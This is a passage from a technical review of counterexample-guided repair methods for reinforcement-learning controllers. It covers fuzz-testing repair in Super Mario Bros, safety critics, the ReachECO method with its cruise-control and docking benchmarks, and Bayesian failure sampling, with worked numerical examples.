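| Two-legged walker | 41 | 145 | 41 | 0 | 8 million | 2.82 million |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 1.2 million | 420,000 |

The walker that trained only on counterexamples failed more than three times as often as the original, because it never learned the original's ordinary behaviour. Adding ordinary runs to the training fixed this but didn't make the walker safer than the original. The paper's table lists 89 failures for the pendulum after the local update, but according to its text the search found none. The table also gives 89 for another pendulum controller, so the figure may be a copying error.

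Because the search is designed to find failures, these counts do not measure how often the controller fails in normal use. A count of zero also does not prove that the controller is safe.

A local correction can also break a different requirement. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) gives an example with two robots on a grid. One robot is about to enter a burning cell. If it moves up instead, it avoids the fire but collides with the other robot, which enters the upper cell at the same time. The right correction is to wait one step and then move up. Its method therefore penalises violations of every requirement, not just the one that failed, while training the second policy.

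Both robots use the same network, so correcting one robot's behavior also changes the other's. To limit the damage, the update multiplies r by the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action's result is than the second policy's usual result from that state. The update skips a run if the advantage isn't positive.

Failures also differ in what a correction can achieve. In some, the robot has a safe route to the goal. In others, it can stay safe only by giving up the goal. In the rest, it starts in an unsafe state, so no correction can help. The method first treats every failure as if a safe route existed. It then retrains on the failures that remain, with safety as the only objective from just before the violation. This could sacrifice reward unnecessarily if a safe route existed but the first round failed to learn it.

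### Copying safe runs

One can also search for a replacement directly in the simulator. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) does this for the video game Super Mario Bros. The search tries sequences of actions and backs up whenever Mario dies, until it completes the level. The places where it had to back up are dangerous but survivable, so they make good tests. A genetic algorithm then mutates the successful run into many others, favouring runs that earn a high reward and visit new states.

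If the controller fails a test, the method collects the steps of successful runs that pass nearby, including steps from before the test begins. It trains the controller to imitate them with a loss that includes the term

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where a* is the action in the successful run, Q is the controller's estimate of future reward, and m(a) is a margin that is zero for a* and positive for every other action. Suppose a* is to jump, with an estimate of 2.0, while running has 2.5 and the margin is 0.8. The loss is then 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3, and it reaches zero once jumping leads by 0.8. To avoid a sudden shift, training starts with the controller's own runs and gradually raises the share of safe examples to one half.

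On level 4 of the game, the first repair fixed most of the failing tests but made others fail, and the controller became less safe overall. Tappler and colleagues then repaired it again, using both the old and new failures. After that, only one test still failed, in three of five repetitions.

On level 3, the first repair passed nearly every test but earned a low reward, because Mario now died at a point that no test covered. Adding safe examples from that point solved the problem. Continuing ordinary training for the same number of episodes didn't make the level 3 controller safer, and it could make the level 4 controller less safe.

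They also repaired a controller for a grid with lava, which reduced the share of failing tests to 0.62%, probably from 1.6%. The paper's text gives the original share as 16%, but its chart stops at about 3%.

### Constraints and a safety critic

In all the methods so far, a counterexample pushes the controller in some direction without requiring it to pass. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose treating each counterexample as a constraint. The controller must earn as much reward as possible, subject to

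V(s₀) ≥ 0 for every known counterexample s₀

where s₀ is a starting state and V(s₀) is the lowest safety score along the run that begins there. Checking this directly would take a full simulation of every counterexample each time the weights change. The gradients also tend to explode, because each run applies the network many times in succession.

They therefore replace V with a safety critic, a second network that predicts the score from the starting state. The critic can be wrong, so the method corrects both networks in turn:

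1. It retrains the critic until the prediction is below zero for every counterexample that still fails.
2. It retrains the controller to maximise reward while the critic's prediction is at least zero for every counterexample.

Suppose a car that starts at 25 metres per second hits the obstacle, but the critic predicts that it stops 2 metres short. The constraint in step 2 then seems to hold, so step 2 would not change the controller. Step 1 therefore corrects the prediction first.

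This loop may never end. After the controller changes, the critic trains on the new controller's failures and may become less accurate on the old ones. The controller can then return to its original weights, which the critic now wrongly predicts to be safe, and the cycle starts again. Keeping the old failing runs in the critic's training data prevents this particular cycle. But the outer loop, which searches for further counterexamples, is still not guaranteed to end. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work, so it is unclear how often either problem would occur in practice.

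### Going back to the step where a correction still works

ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, corrects a controller without changing the whole network. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues train these controllers by gradient descent but build them from small lookup tables, so ReachECO can change the action in one cell without changing the action in any other.

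The method alternates between checking forwards and repairing backwards:

1. It starts with boxes that cover all the initial states and computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach one step later. It repeats this step by step.
2. It stops at any box from which the controller's action might lead to an unsafe state, either at the next step or on the way there.
3. It looks for a different action that is safe from that box.
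4. If there is none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
5. It records every safe alternative as a constraint. A solver then picks one action for each cell so that all the constraints hold, while trying to stay close to the original controller.
6. It resumes the forward check from the earliest step that the repair could have affected.

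For a box to have a safe continuation, there must be a safe action after which every box the system could reach also has a safe action, and so on for the required number of steps.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and chooses an action once a second. Its controller lets it coast from 60 metres before an obstacle to 40, then to 20, and then into the obstacle. ReachECO starts with the last decision. Braking at 20 metres avoids a crash for one more second, so ReachECO keeps this repair and continues. The car is now 4 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 12 metres per second, and needs 9 metres to stop.

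No action helps there, so ReachECO returns to 20 metres and searches for two safe steps, but finds none. It then returns to 40 metres, where braking leaves the car 24 metres away at 12 metres per second. That is plenty of room, so ReachECO changes the action at 40 metres.

The last step before the crash is the shortest possible counterexample, but it leads to the wrong repair because it contains the collision and not the decision that caused it. A longer piece of the run takes more computation to analyse, but it has to reach back to 40 metres to include a decision worth changing.

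ReachECO can save some of this work by storing states from which every action fails. In the example, it would add the car's states at 4 and 20 metres to its list of known losing states. Later searches can reject an action as soon as it leads to one of them, without following it to the crash.

Two failures may require different actions in the same cell. Since each constraint keeps all the safe alternatives, the solver can often find an action that satisfies both. If it can't, ReachECO moves one of the conflicting constraints a step earlier and searches again. ReachECO can't move constraints that already begin at the initial states, so it returns "unknown" if those conflict with each other.

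### What ReachECO guarantees

If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the initial states can become unsafe within the number of steps it checked. The guarantee covers all future time if the boxes for one step lie entirely inside those for the step before, because the system can then never leave them. Both guarantees require the equations and boxes to cover everything the real system can do. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal.

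Unlike retraining a neural network, ReachECO is also guaranteed to finish, provided that the solver finds a suitable choice of actions whenever one exists. Each failure adds a constraint that the current controller breaks, and there are only finitely many ways to assign actions to cells. The method may drop some constraints to resolve a conflict, but never those that begin at the initial states, so it can't repeat the same assignments forever.

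If some assignment of actions to the same cells would pass the same checks, ReachECO finds a safe one, provided the search considers the actions in that assignment. Considering every action usually takes too much computation. An "unknown" may therefore mean that the search was too narrow or the boxes too coarse. The repair may not be the smallest, because the solver stops after at most 60 seconds and returns the best answer it has found.

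### Results on three benchmarks

In adaptive cruise control (ACC), a car must not hit the one in front, which drives at constant speed. The exact losing set is known for this task, so Kresse and colleagues could test how much knowing it helps. The table gives averages for starting distances of up to 100 metres. The last column gives the share of states in which the controller's action changed at all.

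| Method | Uses the known losing set | Proved safe | Time | States changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining the same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining a ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Adding a patch to a ReLU network | Yes | Verifier can't check it | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only repair | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
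| Further reinforcement learning of a ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

The five controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of sampled runs before the repair. After the repair with the known losing set, none crashed, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because each crash subtracts 2,000 points. Further reinforcement learning was much less reliable. It lowered the reward substantially in some runs, and every version Kresse and colleagues tested still crashed from some starting states close to the losing set.

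A one-step counterexample is enough when the losing set is known, because entering that set already counts as a failure. In tests with starting distances of up to 30 metres, every repair then required looking only one step ahead. Without the losing set, the 100-metre task needed searches of 11 steps or more, which were feasible only when full braking was the single option. At 30 metres, ReachECO took 163 seconds with no information about losing states, 29 seconds when it learned them along the way, and 3 seconds when all of them were known. Both retraining methods in the table correct single steps, so they need the losing set.

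Docking2D is the spacecraft docking task from the ARCH competition. ReachECO proved three controllers safe in 15 to 65 minutes, although runs can take more than 850 steps. The proofs cover a larger starting region than the competition uses, but the controllers were designed to be easy to verify, so the competition's own controller has still not been proved safe.

One of the three controllers needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third was safe in only 75.9% of sampled runs, and its repair changed 3,309 cells. That is less than 0.001% of the cells in its state space, but the extra circuitry nearly doubled the size of the controller.

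In Car2D, a car steers around two obstacles. None of 1,000 sampled runs was unsafe, but the forward check failed at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 of its 40,000 cells. The sampled runs almost never visit some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair removed rare crashes or changed harmless behaviour because the boxes were too large.

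All three systems have at most four state variables. Kresse and colleagues also had to derive the bounds on the motion separately for each one, so applying ReachECO to a new system takes some work.

### Whether varied failures lead to better repairs

Near-copies of a failure matter more in some of these methods than in others. ReachECO has to satisfy every constraint, so ten copies of one failure have the same effect as a single copy. A method that minimises the average cost over all failures gives ten copies ten times the weight of one.

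For example, suppose one number x sets how far a car steers to one side to compensate for wind. The penalty is (x − 1)² for a gust from the left and (x + 1)² for a gust from the right. If nine of ten failures involve gusts from the left, the average penalty is lowest at x = 0.8, where the penalties are 0.04 for a gust from the left and 3.24 for one from the right. With five failures of each kind, the average is lowest at x = 0, where both penalties are 1.

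Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use an average of this kind, but they sample the failures so as to cover many modes. Their method alternates between drawing disturbances y and designs x with probabilities proportional to

p(y) · e^(J(x, y)) for disturbances, and p(x) · e^(−average of J(x, y)) for designs

where J is the cost of a run and p describes which disturbances or designs are plausible. Disturbances that are both likely and harmful therefore come up often, as do designs that handle the current failures well. Dawson and Fan compared this with adversarial gradient descent, in which each disturbance moves towards the nearest peak in the cost and each design moves towards lower cost. Both methods had the same number of candidates and the same simulation budget. They then tested the final designs on 100,000 random disturbances.

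On two of the three systems, a group of drones that must stay in radio contact and a power network, gradient descent produced a final design that handled every failure the method had found, but the random tests revealed many more. The failures found by sampling accurately represented the worst cases. Sampling also produced a much better design for the drones. For the power network, the design from sampling cost more in good conditions but had far fewer extreme failures. On the third system, where robots search for hidden opponents, sampling was only slightly better than gradient descent.

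This is evidence that sampling improves repair, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from having varied failures. Dawson and Fan changed how they searched for designs as well as how they searched for failures, and sampling designs can escape a poor local solution where gradient descent would get stuck. A direct test would use the same repair procedure with two equally large sets of failures, one varied and one made up of near-copies. The results also may not carry over to learned controllers, because the designs in these three systems are flight paths, search paths and generator settings.

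A third method in their comparison trained on ordinary random disturbances and sometimes had a lower average cost than the sampling method, because it wasn't optimized for hard cases. Dawson and Fan suggest combining sampled failures with ordinary cases during repair. The two-legged walker that trained only on its counterexamples illustrates the risk of leaving out the ordinary cases.
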